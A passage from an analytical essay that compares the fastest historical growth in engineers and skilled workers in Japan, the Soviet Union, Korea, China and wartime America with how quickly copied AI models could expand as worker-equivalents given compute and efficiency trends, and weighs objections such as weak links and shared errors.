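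Growth rates above 20% a year are common in this table, but no country sustained one in any kind of enrolment for much longer than ten years. Taiwan's junior colleges grew that fast for a decade, then by 6.2% a year until 1987. The two longest series in the table, Taiwan's industrial vocational schools and Japan's engineering graduates, grew by 9.3% and about 11% a year.

### How the ranking changes

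Each of the four checks on a growth rate (starting number, definition, quality and duration) changes the order of the countries. Taiwan drops out of the ranking for engineers because there is no usable count.

| Condition | Ranking for engineers |
|---|---|
| None | Soviet Union 39.5%, Japan 18.8%, South Korea 12–15% |
| At least 1,000 people at the start | Soviet Union 39.5%, South Korea 12–15%, Japan 11.6% |
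| At least 10,000 people at the start | Soviet Union 39.5%, South Korea 12–15% |
| At least ten years | Soviet Union 16–21%, Japan 18.8%, South Korea 12–15% |
| Qualified people only | Japan 31.7%, Soviet Union 20–30%, South Korea uncertain |
| At least 10,000 people, ten years and qualified people only | Soviet Union 14–21%, possibly South Korea 12–15% |

Japan's rank depends the most on the counting rules. It ranks first if only people with diplomas are counted, because its number of graduates grew from 25 in 1880 to 393 in 1890, or 31.7% a year. Requiring at least 1,000 engineers at the start puts Japan last, and requiring 10,000 removes it from the comparison, because it had that many only after 1910. In the count that isn't limited to diploma holders, including foreign engineers in the 1880 stock would lower growth over that decade from 18.8% to about 10% a year.

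The Soviet workforce grew fastest under most conditions, but its growth rate varies widely with the period and who is counted. The 39.5% annual rate lasted little more than four years and included people whom managers had promoted without training. The number of diploma holders grew by 20 to 30% a year over the same four years, if there were 30,000 to 50,000 of them in 1928. Over the whole period to 1941, the range is 16 to 21% a year, or 14 to 19% if the first five-year plan's engineering graduates count as technicians.

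South Korea ranks higher under stricter conditions. Its rank depends on counting technicians as well as engineers, because it had only about 8,500 engineers in 1961. If the 1961 figure of 19,500 engineers and technicians counts people by job instead of education, some of them lacked qualifications, and the number of qualified people grew faster than 12 to 15%.

### A range for engineers

A reasonable central range for engineers is growth of 10 to 15% a year, sustained for ten to twenty years. At that rate, the number of engineers doubles every five to seven years and reaches 2.6 to 4 times its starting level in a decade. Japan after 1900 and South Korea both fall in this range, under very different governments. The lower end allows for stricter definitions of an engineer, since the number of university graduates alone in Japan grew by slightly less than 10% a year. The upper end is the highest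 plausible figure for South Korea.

The highest defensible growth rate is about 20% a year for roughly a decade, which multiplies the number of engineers by 6.2. This rate is close to the top of the Soviet range and just above the top of the stricter range. Reaching it took guaranteed jobs, narrow degrees, and a state that could send thousands of party members to college. Faster rates come from a very small starting workforce, a few exceptional years, or a looser definition of an engineer.

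### A range for skilled manual workers

Growth in the number of skilled manual workers is harder to judge, although these workers vastly outnumber engineers. The best estimate for the Soviet Union is 5.5% a year. The Korean figure of 3.1% is too low because the later count used a narrower definition.

Test results give another estimate of Korea's growth rate. In 1976, about 27,800 trainees in public and in-plant courses would have passed the basic craftsman's test. Technical high schools had about 124,000 pupils. If a third of them finished each year and 70% passed, they added another 29,000. The total of about 57,000 people a year equals 11% of the 510,000 skilled workers officially estimated for around 1980. Deaths, retirements and moves abroad or into other work probably lowered that rate by at least three percentage points.

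This suggests a central range of about 4 to 8% a year, which would double the number of skilled workers every nine to eighteen years. A defensible maximum is 12%, roughly the rate at which all employment in Korean mining and manufacturing grew from 1972 to 1979. For Korea's skilled workforce to grow faster than that, the skilled share of workers would have had to rise, but most new workers received little or no formal training.

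The number of skilled workers grew more slowly than the number of engineers partly because the group was much larger. Korea had over 30 craftsmen for every engineer in the 1960s, so adding 10% to their number each year required far more instructors, machines and employers willing to train.

A single industry can expand its skilled workforce faster than a whole country can, because it can take skilled people from the rest of the economy. Soviet aircraft factories may have increased their skilled and medium-skilled staff by 75% in a year or two.

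### China under Soviet assistance

China in the 1950s is a good test of these ranges because it was much larger than Japan or Korea and used Soviet methods. According to official statistics, it had 164,000 engineering and technical personnel in 1952, 496,000 in 1957 and 618,000 in 1958. The number grew 24.8% a year over the first five years, with a doubling time of just over three years. That rate is well above the proposed maximum for engineers, even though the starting number was already large.

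Most of these people were not graduate engineers. Chinese colleges produced about 130,000 engineering graduates from 1949 to 1958, fewer than a third of the 454,000 people added between 1952 and 1958 alone. The rest must have been mainly technicians from secondary schools and workers promoted from the shop floor.

According to the same statistics, the 130,000 graduates were four times the total of the previous twenty years, which implies about 32,500 earlier graduates. If all of them were still working in China in 1949, the number of graduate engineers rose fivefold in ten years, or 17.5% a year. Emigration and deaths would make the true rate higher, while engineers educated abroad or before the late 1920s would make it lower. The 17.5% rate is above the central range but below 20%. For engineers and technicians together, the Chinese figures suggest that growth of 25% a year is possible for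 five or six years.

The skills of China's industrial workforce kept pace with its growth until 1957. The number of industrial workers grew by 12.8% a year from 1952, and the number of engineers and technicians per 1,000 workers rose from 33 to 55. Official labour productivity rose by 52%, but fixed assets per worker rose by 49%, so better equipment may explain much of the gain. In 1958, during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for sudden industrial growth, the recorded number of industrial workers jumped from 9.0 million to 25.6 million, and the ratio of engineers and technicians fell to 24 per 1,000. Some of that jump was relabelling, because the 1958 count took in small local enterprises.

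Official sources also report 5.4 million completed apprenticeships in the country by mid-1959. That total covers the whole economy and is not backed by any test of what the apprentices had learned, so it is poor evidence for a higher maximum for skilled workers.

The Soviet Union helped China through the "156 Projects", copies of whole Soviet factories. Soviet records list 5,092 technical personnel in China between 1952 and 1959, though no total is fully reliable (Giorcelli and Li, 2026, *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*). The experts were expected to stay three years on average. If they did, about 1,900 were in China at any one time, or one for every 86 Chinese engineers and technicians in 1952. In Japan in 1880, by contrast, foreign engineers in state service slightly outnumbered Japanese ones. The Soviet experts were too few to teach most of the newcomers, and they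 concentrated on engineers, production supervisors and skilled technicians in the new plants. Engineers took classes in mathematics, physics, chemistry and planning, and supervisors learned quality control and how to manage workers.

The benefits of this training lasted much longer than those of the equipment. When the alliance broke down in 1960, some steel plants had received both equipment and training, some only equipment, and others neither. Delays had largely determined which plants received what, so Giorcelli and Li could compare the three groups over four decades. Plants with only equipment did better than those with neither for about six years, but their advantage then shrank and was no longer significant after twenty years. Plants that also received training produced around 20% more than the equipment-only plants within twenty years and roughly 50% more after forty.

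The plants that finished on time had similar characteristics and trends to the others beforehand, so better initial management, rather than training, is unlikely to explain why the gap kept widening. The trained plants also developed new steelmaking processes and replaced Soviet machines as they became obsolete, which took abilities that a count of engineers doesn't measure.

### China after 1999

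China's government sharply increased university admissions in 1999, but students who began four-year courses that year did not graduate until 2003. China already had a very large number of engineers. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Number of Scientific and Technical Personnel in State-owned Enterprises and Institutions* lists 4.80 million engineering staff in 1990, 5.65 million in 1999 and 5.32 million in 2001. People who moved to private firms also left this count, so the fall after 1999 does not mean that China lost engineers.

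The state's category of engineering staff must include many technicians. The Census Bureau's *Scientists and Engineers in China* estimates that in 1990 the country had about six scientists and engineers per 1,000 economically active people. With an active population of roughly 650 million, that is about 3.9 million, fewer than the engineering staff of state-owned units alone.

With a workforce this large, even a huge expansion of higher education raises the growth rate only gradually. Suppose 200,000 new people a year had been joining the 5.32 million, and this intake had then quadrupled over ten years. The intake would have grown by 15% a year, but the workforce would have grown by only 6.5% a year, even if nobody had retired. To grow by 12%, China would have needed about 640,000 more engineers and technicians in the first year, on top of replacing everyone who left. So the growth in Chinese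 graduates after 1999 cannot raise the maximum growth rate for engineers without a matching count of people at work. A count of graduates would also need to separate four-year degrees from shorter courses.

### American war training, 1940 to 1945

American war training shows how quickly people can learn narrow tasks when experienced supervisors and working plants are available. It is weak evidence of how fast a catch-up economy can grow, because the United States was already the world's largest industrial economy in 1940.

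In August 1940 the US government founded the Training Within Industry Service (TWI) to help war contractors train new workers. One of its first problems was a shortage of 350 lens grinders. According to *More on TWI*, an article on the manufacturing website AllAboutLean, the service cut their training from sixty months to less than four. By 1945 the training reportedly took less than six weeks.

The usual way to train workers quickly was to divide a skilled job into simple operations and teach each worker one or a few of them, so a new grinder trained in six weeks did not learn five years' worth of optics. Training Within Industry Service's *Meeting the Need for Skilled Workers in a New Airplane Engine Plant* describes how the Wright Corporation planned to staff a factory that would need 10,000 employees by January 1942, including 8,000 in the machine shop. Wright broke skilled jobs into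 operations, forecast how many people each would need, and trained machine operators both before and after hiring them. Wright also kept an apprenticeship programme.

The Training Within Industry Service's *Training Within Industry Program* recommends intensive on-the-job instruction for "production specialists" and a separate apprenticeship for a "limited number" of all-round mechanics. American war training is therefore no reason to raise the 12% maximum for skilled manual workers, since most of its trainees belong in another category.

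TWI mainly taught supervisors how to teach. Its standard course taught ten people in five two-hour sessions. AllAboutLean's *Training within Industry* reports about 1 million certificates for Job Instruction, the course on how to train workers, 490,000 for Job Relations and 244,000 for Job Methods. One supervisor could earn all three, so the total of about 1.7 million certificates is not a count of people.

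Such short courses need few teachers. An instructor who taught two groups of ten a week for fifty weeks could certify 1,000 supervisors a year, so 200 full-time instructors could have awarded the million Job Instruction certificates in five years. Each supervisor could then train workers in a plant that already had the machines.

Even so, the programme had too few trainers. Bianchi and Giorcelli (2019), in *Not All Management Training Is Created Equal*, studied the 11,575 firms that applied. Instructors took a six-week course in Washington and then visited firms in groups of five. The administrators repeatedly missed their targets because they lacked money and staff, and some firms waited years or received no training.

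Officials assigned instructors to areas without considering their specialties or whether they worked part-time, so similar firms received different training more or less by chance. Bianchi and Giorcelli found that, depending on the course, sales, productivity and return on assets grew by 1.5 to 5.5% a year more in trained firms than in firms that applied but were never trained. Ten years later, firms trained in two areas were 15 to 18% more productive.

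The paper's overall result is more convincing than its comparison between courses. It describes twenty hours of training per module, twice the standard length that AllAboutLean reports. It also classifies Job Relations as factory operations, including machine maintenance and lighting, whereas the service's own description of supervisor training mentions instruction, work methods and working relationships. The results concern firms' performance, so they do not show how many workers became skilled.

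For professional staff, the government paid for short courses in engineering, science and management at about 200 universities. *Business School Starts Its New Retraining*, in The Harvard Crimson, describes a fifteen-week course at Harvard that enrolled 110 business and professional men. The course retrained experienced people for war production, which is much faster than training them from the beginning.

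### What limited growth

The table below uses the training-capacity formula from the first section to test whether schools could have produced these growth rates. It gives the share of engineers who would have had to teach, assuming a five-year course, 20 students per teacher, a 30% drop-out rate and no losses from the existing stock of engineers.

| Case | Growth per year | Share who would have to teach | Main limit on growth |
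|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, engineers, 1900–1920 | 11.6% | 5% | Training places; before the mid-1890s, jobs |
| South Korea, engineers and technicians, 1961–1981 | 12.4% | 6% | Teachers |
| Soviet Union, engineers with diplomas, 1928–1941 | 16–21% | 8–11% | Eligible school-leavers and course length |
| China, graduate engineers, 1949–1958 | 17.5% | 9% | Probably eligible school-leavers |
| China, engineers and technicians, 1952–1957 | 24.8% | 14% | Probably eligible school-leavers |
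| Soviet Union, engineers in industry, 1928–1932 | 39.5% | 31% | Course length, which promotion avoided |

The formula gives roughly the right growth rate for qualified engineers. In Japan, the share of engineers who worked in schools fell from 11% in 1900 to 4% in 1920, a range that includes the 5% in the table. The Soviet Union had about 510,000 students in 1932/33. If 36% of them studied engineering, the same share as among graduates, they needed about 9,200 teachers, equal to 12% of the engineers in industry.

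The formula is also correct for the Soviet rate of 39.5%, which courses cannot explain because 31% of engineers would have had to teach, and no country had that many teaching. China's 24.8% is borderline. Technicians' courses were shorter than five years, so a smaller share would have had to teach, but promotion must have helped too.

A plausible result does not prove that teachers were the main limit. For about 15 years, Japan trained more engineers than its industry could employ. The Soviet Union had jobs for everyone but too few workers with a secondary education. Most of its recruits could not graduate before the first five-year plan ended. China had about a million secondary-school pupils in 1949 and eight times as many by 1958.

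South Korea had plenty of school-leavers, and its colleges coped with a shortage of professors by teaching 56 engineering students per professor. If four fifths of the students enrolled in 1982 finished a four-year course, they would have raised the stock of engineers and technicians by 14% a year, even without the two-year colleges. In Taiwan the schools kept growing, but many graduates left for the United States because there were too few suitable jobs and too little advanced training at home. The formula describes the output of Taiwan's colleges much better than the number of engineers Taiwan had.

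Different limits applied to skilled manual workers. Soviet factories ran out of experienced instructors, and Korean companies cut their training once the boom ended. American war plants shortened courses so much that the formula no longer gives realistic growth rates. With a four-month course, no drop-outs and 5% of the workers teaching 20 trainees each, it gives eightfold growth in a year, but long before that a plant would run out of recruits, machines or supervisors who knew the whole job.

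## How fast the number of AI workers can grow by copying

A new copy of a trained AI model has the same abilities as the original, so it doesn't need the teachers and years of study that a new engineer does. But every copy needs computing power for as long as it works. The number of AI workers can therefore grow only as fast as the world installs chips and finds ways to do the same work with less computing.

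### What a copy consists of

A trained model is a file of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Kimi K2.6, a large model that anyone can download, has a trillion parameters. They take up about 500 gigabytes, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an article by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Copying a file of that size to another data centre costs very little.

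Many running copies of a model can share one file of parameters. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips loads the parameters once and can serve several hundred users from them at once. Each running copy adds only a record of the text it is working on. For Kimi K2.6, this record takes up about 280 megabytes at 8,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) and about 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, which coding work easily reaches. The chips have to reread the whole record for each new token.

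The same chips can run far fewer copies of an AI on long tasks than on short ones. Epoch AI estimated how much text Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6. They could produce 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input. At 35 tokens a second for each copy, roughly the slowest speed that users find acceptable, that is enough for 570 million copies on short requests or 14 million on long ones.

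A running copy also differs from a worker-equivalent, which is the amount of AI operation that does as much of a stated kind of work as one skilled person. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* converts tokens into workers in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second uses the number of tokens a model needs to do a person's work. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day's work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens.

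A copy that writes 35 tokens a second around the clock produces 3 million tokens a day. That equals 13 people when measured by thinking speed, or between 0.4 and 4 people when measured on the software tasks.

### The jump on existing chips

When a developer finishes a model that can do a new kind of work, the number of worker-equivalents for that work jumps from zero to as many as the available chips can run. This is the extreme case of the small-base effect. A percentage growth rate for the first day would be meaningless, so the size of the jump is more informative.

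*Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes several estimates of that size. One, from an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is that by about 2027 the computers used to train a model could run millions of copies of it. An earlier estimate was about 300,000 copies of GPT-4, each writing ten words a second. In 24 hours, they would produce as many words as 1.4 million people think in eight hours, although GPT-4 could not do most people's jobs.

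A developer can make the jump larger by moving chips from training and experiments to running copies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips soon after it released GPT-5, and used about 44% of it to run models for users. Switching the rest over would have stopped the company's own research and multiplied the number of copies by 2.3, an increase it could make only once.

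Of the four countries, Taiwan is the closest parallel to copying AI workers. It gained thousands of engineers in a few years because they had already trained abroad. The supply of engineers abroad shrank as they came home, but an AI developer can repeat a sudden increase in its number of AI workers each time a new model can do work that earlier models could not.

### Computing power divided by need

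After the jump, the number of AI workers for a given kind of work follows from a simple identity:

worker-equivalents = computing power available for running models / computing power per worker-equivalent.

The number of AI workers grows when there are more or better chips, or when the same work needs less computing. The total growth factor is the product of the growth factors from these two changes.

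Suppose a model starts with 1 million worker-equivalents, and that each year total computing power grows 2.5-fold while the computing power each worker-equivalent needs falls to a third of its previous level. The number of worker-equivalents then grows 7.5-fold a year, reaching 7.5 million after one year and 56 million after two, and doubles about every four months. In the fastest catch-up economies, the number of engineers doubled in about five to seven years.

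The same calculation also works in money:

worker-equivalents = spending on running models / price of a worker-equivalent.

Both versions are correct, but mixing them counts some of the growth twice. Part of a tenfold fall in prices comes from chips that do more per dollar, and the 2.5-fold growth in computing power already includes those chips. Multiplying the two figures would therefore overstate the growth of the AI workforce, at 25-fold a year.

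Growth in AI work can be calculated from computing power or from spending and prices, and consistent figures give the same answer. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, so 2.5 times as much computing power takes 1.7 times as much spending. If the work also needs a third as much computing and profit margins stay the same, its price falls by a factor of 3 × 1.49, or about 4.5. Spending 1.7 times as much at that price buys roughly 7.5 times as much work, which matches the 2.5 × 3 calculated from computing power.

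### How fast computing power grows

The 2.5 in the example comes from data on chip sales. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. But the growth rate in the identity is that of the stock of chips at work. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year and few chips wore out, the stock would eventually grow at that rate too. For now it is growing somewhat faster, because the 2023 surge left sales large relative to the chips already installed. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock tripled in 2025.

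Epoch AI projects that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce with a model of fixed size will grow 3.4 times a year. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can fetch data, grows slightly faster, at 4.1 times a year. Bandwidth limits long tasks the most, but over several years the slower growth of raw computing power determines how fast token output grows.

A single company can add computing power faster than the industry as a whole for a while, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2025. But those two and xAI together already used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power that year, so even taking over all the rest would increase their combined total only three- to fivefold.

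Electricity is another limit. In data from January 2026, the world's AI chips had more computing power than 15 million H100s and needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). If power use grew as fast as computing power, at 2.5-fold a year, it would reach at least 25 gigawatts after one year and 62 after two. The actual requirement would be lower, because new chips do more with each watt. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, now measures how many coding agents (running copies that work through a task in many steps) a system can serve per megawatt. In its first results, Nvidia's Blackwell chips served many more agents per megawatt than the previous generation.

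Data centres take longer to build than chips. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years, and in that time quarterly chip sales would grow more than sixfold at the current rate. Companies therefore have to start construction well before they know how much work their models will be able to do, much as Hungary's planners had to expand secondary schools long before they needed the graduates.

Existing users also compete for the chips. The amount of text that AI providers process has been growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as the capacity to run a fixed model. Epoch AI expects this to push up the price of the largest models and move everyday users to smaller ones. The comparison is rough because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models processing this text are. Still, total computing power may be a poor guide to how much is available for new kinds of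 work.

### How fast the need per worker falls

Developers rarely publish how much computing their models use, so most evidence on efficiency comes from prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated what it cost to run models on three sets of test problems between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on difficult science questions, 11.7 on competition mathematics and 4.7 on software engineering.

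They then tried to separate the effect of better software from the effects of cheaper chips and thinner profit margins by looking at models that anyone can download and run, since competition should keep the price of those close to the cost of the hardware. The cost of reaching a given score with these models fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year in both science and mathematics. Removing the improvement in chips leaves a fall of slightly more than threefold a year, the figure used in the example above.

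The threefold rate applies to a buyer who always switches to the best-value model. When Gundlach and colleagues included every downloadable model, even those that an earlier model beat on both price and score, the cost in science fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, a smaller drop than better chips alone would produce. The result for software engineering, the test closest to paid work, rests on 13 data points and is consistent with rising costs.

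More recent estimates vary widely. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a page that summarizes the institute's reports, the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, measured on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Dividing by the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in chips leaves an 8.7-fold yearly fall from other causes, which may include shrinking profit margins.

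At the other extreme, *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the price per token at constant quality fell by only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The estimate comes from a price index built from more than 21,000 posted prices and a scale of model ability. Prices fell by a factor of 1.7 a year, and better chips would explain most of that, leaving a factor of about 1.1 for everything else. Other reasonable statistical choices give declines of 29 to 59% a year. Half of the total decline came in two months when cheaper capable models arrived, and the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

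The 13-fold figure is for the cheapest way to reach a given test score, while Zhu covers the whole market, where many buyers pay more than they need to. The 13-fold figure is therefore more relevant to an employer looking for the cheapest way to get a job done, although test questions are short and have known answers, unlike most jobs.

The price per token is also the wrong measure of what AI workers cost if newer models use more tokens on each task. The price of a completed task would be better. The first version of Zhu's paper reported a result for that price, but the revised version withdraws it. In the revised version, the price falls in one of three series and rises in the other two, but none of the series is precise enough to show whether the price fell or rose. The main reason is that the number of tokens each model needs per task was available only for the summer of 2026.

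The table combines these estimates with three rates of growth in computing power. Each cell gives the growth factor per year and the doubling time.

| Need per worker-equivalent | Computing power grows 2.5× | Computing power grows 3× | Computing power grows 3.4× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not change | 2.5× (9.1 months) | 3.0× (7.6 months) | 3.4× (6.8 months) |
| Falls 1.1-fold, from Zhu's index | 2.8× (8.2 months) | 3.3× (7.0 months) | 3.7× (6.3 months) |
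| Falls threefold, from Gundlach and colleagues | 7.5× (4.1 months) | 9.0× (3.8 months) | 10.2× (3.6 months) |
| Falls 8.7-fold, from Epoch AI's 13-fold fall in cost | 22× (2.7 months) | 26× (2.6 months) | 30× (2.5 months) |

Efficiency is the more uncertain of the two inputs. The growth factor varies by about a third across the three rates for computing power, but almost ninefold across the efficiency estimates. I put most weight on the middle of the table, but the first row is more secure because it needs no assumption about efficiency. Even in that row, the number of AI workers doubles in seven to nine months.

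All of the growth rates in the table hold performance fixed, so they don't apply when a company keeps switching to the newest model, as companies often do. The cost of running the best available model on the same tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. If a company's spending on running such models grew by a factor of 1.7 a year, the number of copies it could afford would fall by 44% to 91% a year. The company would have fewer AI workers, but each could do harder tasks.

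### Estimates of the AI workforce

The most detailed published estimate is Epoch AI's for OpenAI. It starts with the chips OpenAI used to run models, equivalent to about 480,000 H100s, which could have produced 10 to 100 trillion GPT-5 tokens a day. A second estimate, based on usage, falls within that range. About 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each come to 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter more for other companies' software brings the total to about 20 trillion.

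The estimate then uses 19 trillion tokens a day as its middle value. Dividing that by a person's 240,000 tokens of thought a day gives 80 million digital workers. Dividing instead by the tokens GPT-5 needed for a day's worth of software tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two approaches to get a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

The top of that interval is 750 times the bottom. At the illustrative growth rate of 7.5 times a year, the AI workforce would take more than three years to grow that much, so the uncertainty about its current size is equivalent to about three years of growth. The growth rate does not depend on the starting number, as long as the conversion from tokens to workers stays the same.

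Other researchers estimate the number of workers by comparing chips with the human brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same chips equal only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI writes that this is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only 70 times 100,000. Nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, and we can learn little from the brain's efficiency about how many tokens a model needs to fix a piece of software. The token method seems better for work that models already do.

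In a newer report, from October 2026, Epoch AI calculates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could hold 33 to 171 million agents at once if they all ran a frontier model (one of the most capable available), or billions if they ran efficient downloadable models. These are running copies, so they are not directly comparable to the 7 million digital workers.

Copies may also think faster than people, which complicates such counts. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will run about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power. Running nonstop, they would do as much thinking as 50 million people working around the clock, or 150 million working eight hours a day. But the forecast is for superintelligent systems and assumes large gains in efficiency during 2027.

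### What the copies can do unaided

Copies of a model count as worker-equivalents only for work the model can do. If a model cannot design a bridge, a million copies of it add no bridge engineers, however much computing power they have.

METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model reached "at least" 16 hours, about the most METR's current tasks can measure. Sixteen hours is two working days, while an engineer's projects often last months.

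If an AI worker succeeds half the time, failures are easy to recognize, and each attempt has the same chance of success, a completed task takes two attempts on average. Each worker-equivalent then needs twice the computing power, which halves the number of worker-equivalents but does not slow their growth rate as long as the failure rate stays constant. But when failures are hard to recognize, a skilled person has to check every result, and the number of checkers cannot double every four months.

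In AI research, models have quickly learned to reproduce existing results, which is much easier than coming up with an idea worth a paper. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce a published paper's findings when given its code and data, the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that tests of AI ability may not reflect how much research companies have automated. It proposes tracking more direct measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of staff. That share should rise if AI is replacing researchers on a large scale, but it would also rise if companies bought more chips for larger experiments.

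In September 2026, Anthropic reported roughly 30,000 agents working at once on one of its internal platforms. This isn't equivalent to 30,000 researchers, because one employee can start dozens of agents, several agents can share a single task, and an agent that reads a log file for a minute counts as much as one that runs an experiment all day. If each agent wrote 35 tokens a second without stopping, the conversions above would make their combined work equal to that of between 11,000 and 380,000 people, but only on tasks the agents can complete.

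## Whether the human record is a fair baseline for copied AI workers

At the highest growth rate that any country plausibly sustained for a decade, the number of engineers doubled in just under four years. The number of AI workers could double in less than one. The comparison matters only if something like the following argument holds:

1. A shortage of skilled people held back past industrializations.
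2. The time needed to teach people limited how fast a country could end that shortage.
3. Copying removes this limit for any task that a model can do.
4. So where skill is the constraint, growth could be much faster than it ever was with people.

"Growth" in the last line can mean growth in the amount of skilled work or in economic output, and an argument can hold for one but not the other.

### Whether skill was the constraint

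The clearest evidence that a lack of skill held industry back comes from China's steel plants, where Soviet equipment gave a lasting advantage only if Soviet training came with it. The Meiji government also paid some foreign teachers as much as ten new Japanese engineers combined, which makes little sense unless teachers like these were very scarce.

But capital, demand or institutions often mattered more than the supply of skilled workers. For about 15 years, Japan's early engineering graduates struggled to find work, so the country was not short of engineers. Soviet productivity recovered most in metals, where the state had concentrated its investment. In Tinbergen's experience, many of the poorest countries mainly lacked projects that were ready to start.

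A defender of the premise could reply that a country may have idle graduates and still lack skill. Few Japanese factories had managers who knew what to do with an engineer, so the missing skills were ones the colleges did not teach. This reply is reasonable for Japan, but it makes the premise hard to test, because almost any failure to use engineers could be described as a lack of some other skill. A lack of skill was probably the main constraint in Japan in the 1870s, in Soviet industry during the first five-year plan and in parts of Korean industry during the boom of the mid-1970s, but it was not the main constraint for the whole of any of these countries' industrialization.

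### Whether teaching set the pace

Even where skill was scarce, slow teaching was not always the direct cause. Soviet institutes, for example, had too few applicants who had finished secondary school. This barely weakens the argument about slow teaching, because finishing secondary school also takes years.

The lack of jobs is a more serious objection. If Japanese industry had wanted more engineers in the 1880s, the schools could presumably have trained more. So the historical growth rate of 10 to 15% a year is probably lower than teaching alone would have allowed.

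The training-capacity formula gives a rough idea of how much lower. With a tenth of all engineers teaching and no drop-outs, it gave a doubling time of 3.2 years. On the most cautious estimate, which assumes no gains in efficiency, the number of AI workers doubles in about nine months. The objection therefore narrows the gap considerably, from roughly seven to ten times as fast as the historical record to about four times as fast as this optimistic case for people.

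Countries also filled skilled jobs without first training people to do them. Taiwan recruited engineers from abroad, and the Soviet Union promoted people who had not yet qualified. A company that gives a model work it cannot yet do well is repeating the Soviet method, and its count of AI workers will be as misleading as the Soviet count of skilled workers.

### What copies cannot supply

Much industrial skill is physical, hard to put into words, or useful only in one firm. A copied AI worker cannot detect by touch that a cutting tool is going blunt, and it can identify which of a factory's suppliers sends bad castings only if someone has recorded it.

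*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has some evidence on knowledge of this last kind. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, the sets of code changes that developers submit for colleagues to check. Developers who started using AI tools submitted 44% more pull requests in code collections created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, an increase small enough to be chance. Old code probably depends more on what long-serving staff remember, which could explain the difference. However, the newer code also used more modern technology, and the study cannot fully separate the two explanations.

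Copying changes how a firm's own knowledge spreads. Once somebody has written down how an old system works, every copy can read it the same day. Soviet factories in 1930–31 had to keep teaching new workers the same things, because the average worker left within eight months. Each firm still has to do the writing, and some of what its people know will never be written down. This limits which tasks copies can do, but it does not slow growth in the number of copies doing the tasks they can.

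Copies of one model also share its errors. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 5% of its designs. An independent checker who misses 10% of those mistakes lets 0.5% of the designs through with a mistake. A second copy that overlooks everything the first one overlooked lets through the full 5%. Real copies fall in between, because a model can catch mistakes on a second reading that it missed on the first.

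A company can use a different developer's model to check the copies' work. Once a developer has found and corrected an error in its own model, it can also replace every copy, whereas retraining thousands of engineers would take years. But until someone finds the error, it may be in every design. A count of worker-equivalents that leaves out the cost of independent checking is therefore too high.

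The last objection is that catch-up economies copied methods that already worked. Narrowly trained Soviet engineers could run a steel shop because a foreign firm had designed it. Frontier work has no finished example to follow. The Stanford economist Charles Jones observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

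The efficiency estimates behind the fastest AI growth rates come from test problems with known answers, so they are a reasonable guide for established methods. The comparison with catch-up economies is also fairest for such methods. Nobody has shown that the estimates hold for original research, where what models can do changes with every release.

### Weak links

Even if copies can do a large share of skilled work, output still depends on everything else. A construction company with an unlimited supply of free bridge designs can build only as many bridges as its cranes, permits and site crews allow. Economists call the scarcest part of a process a weak link.

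*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy that produces everything by combining many tasks. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is zero, the tasks combine in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers. If σ is below one, every task is essential, and output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks. If σ is one or more, output has no such limit.

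Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. In their model it can be no higher than the elasticity between capital and labour, for which they cite published estimates of 0.3 to 0.7. They also point to computers' share of US private business income, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

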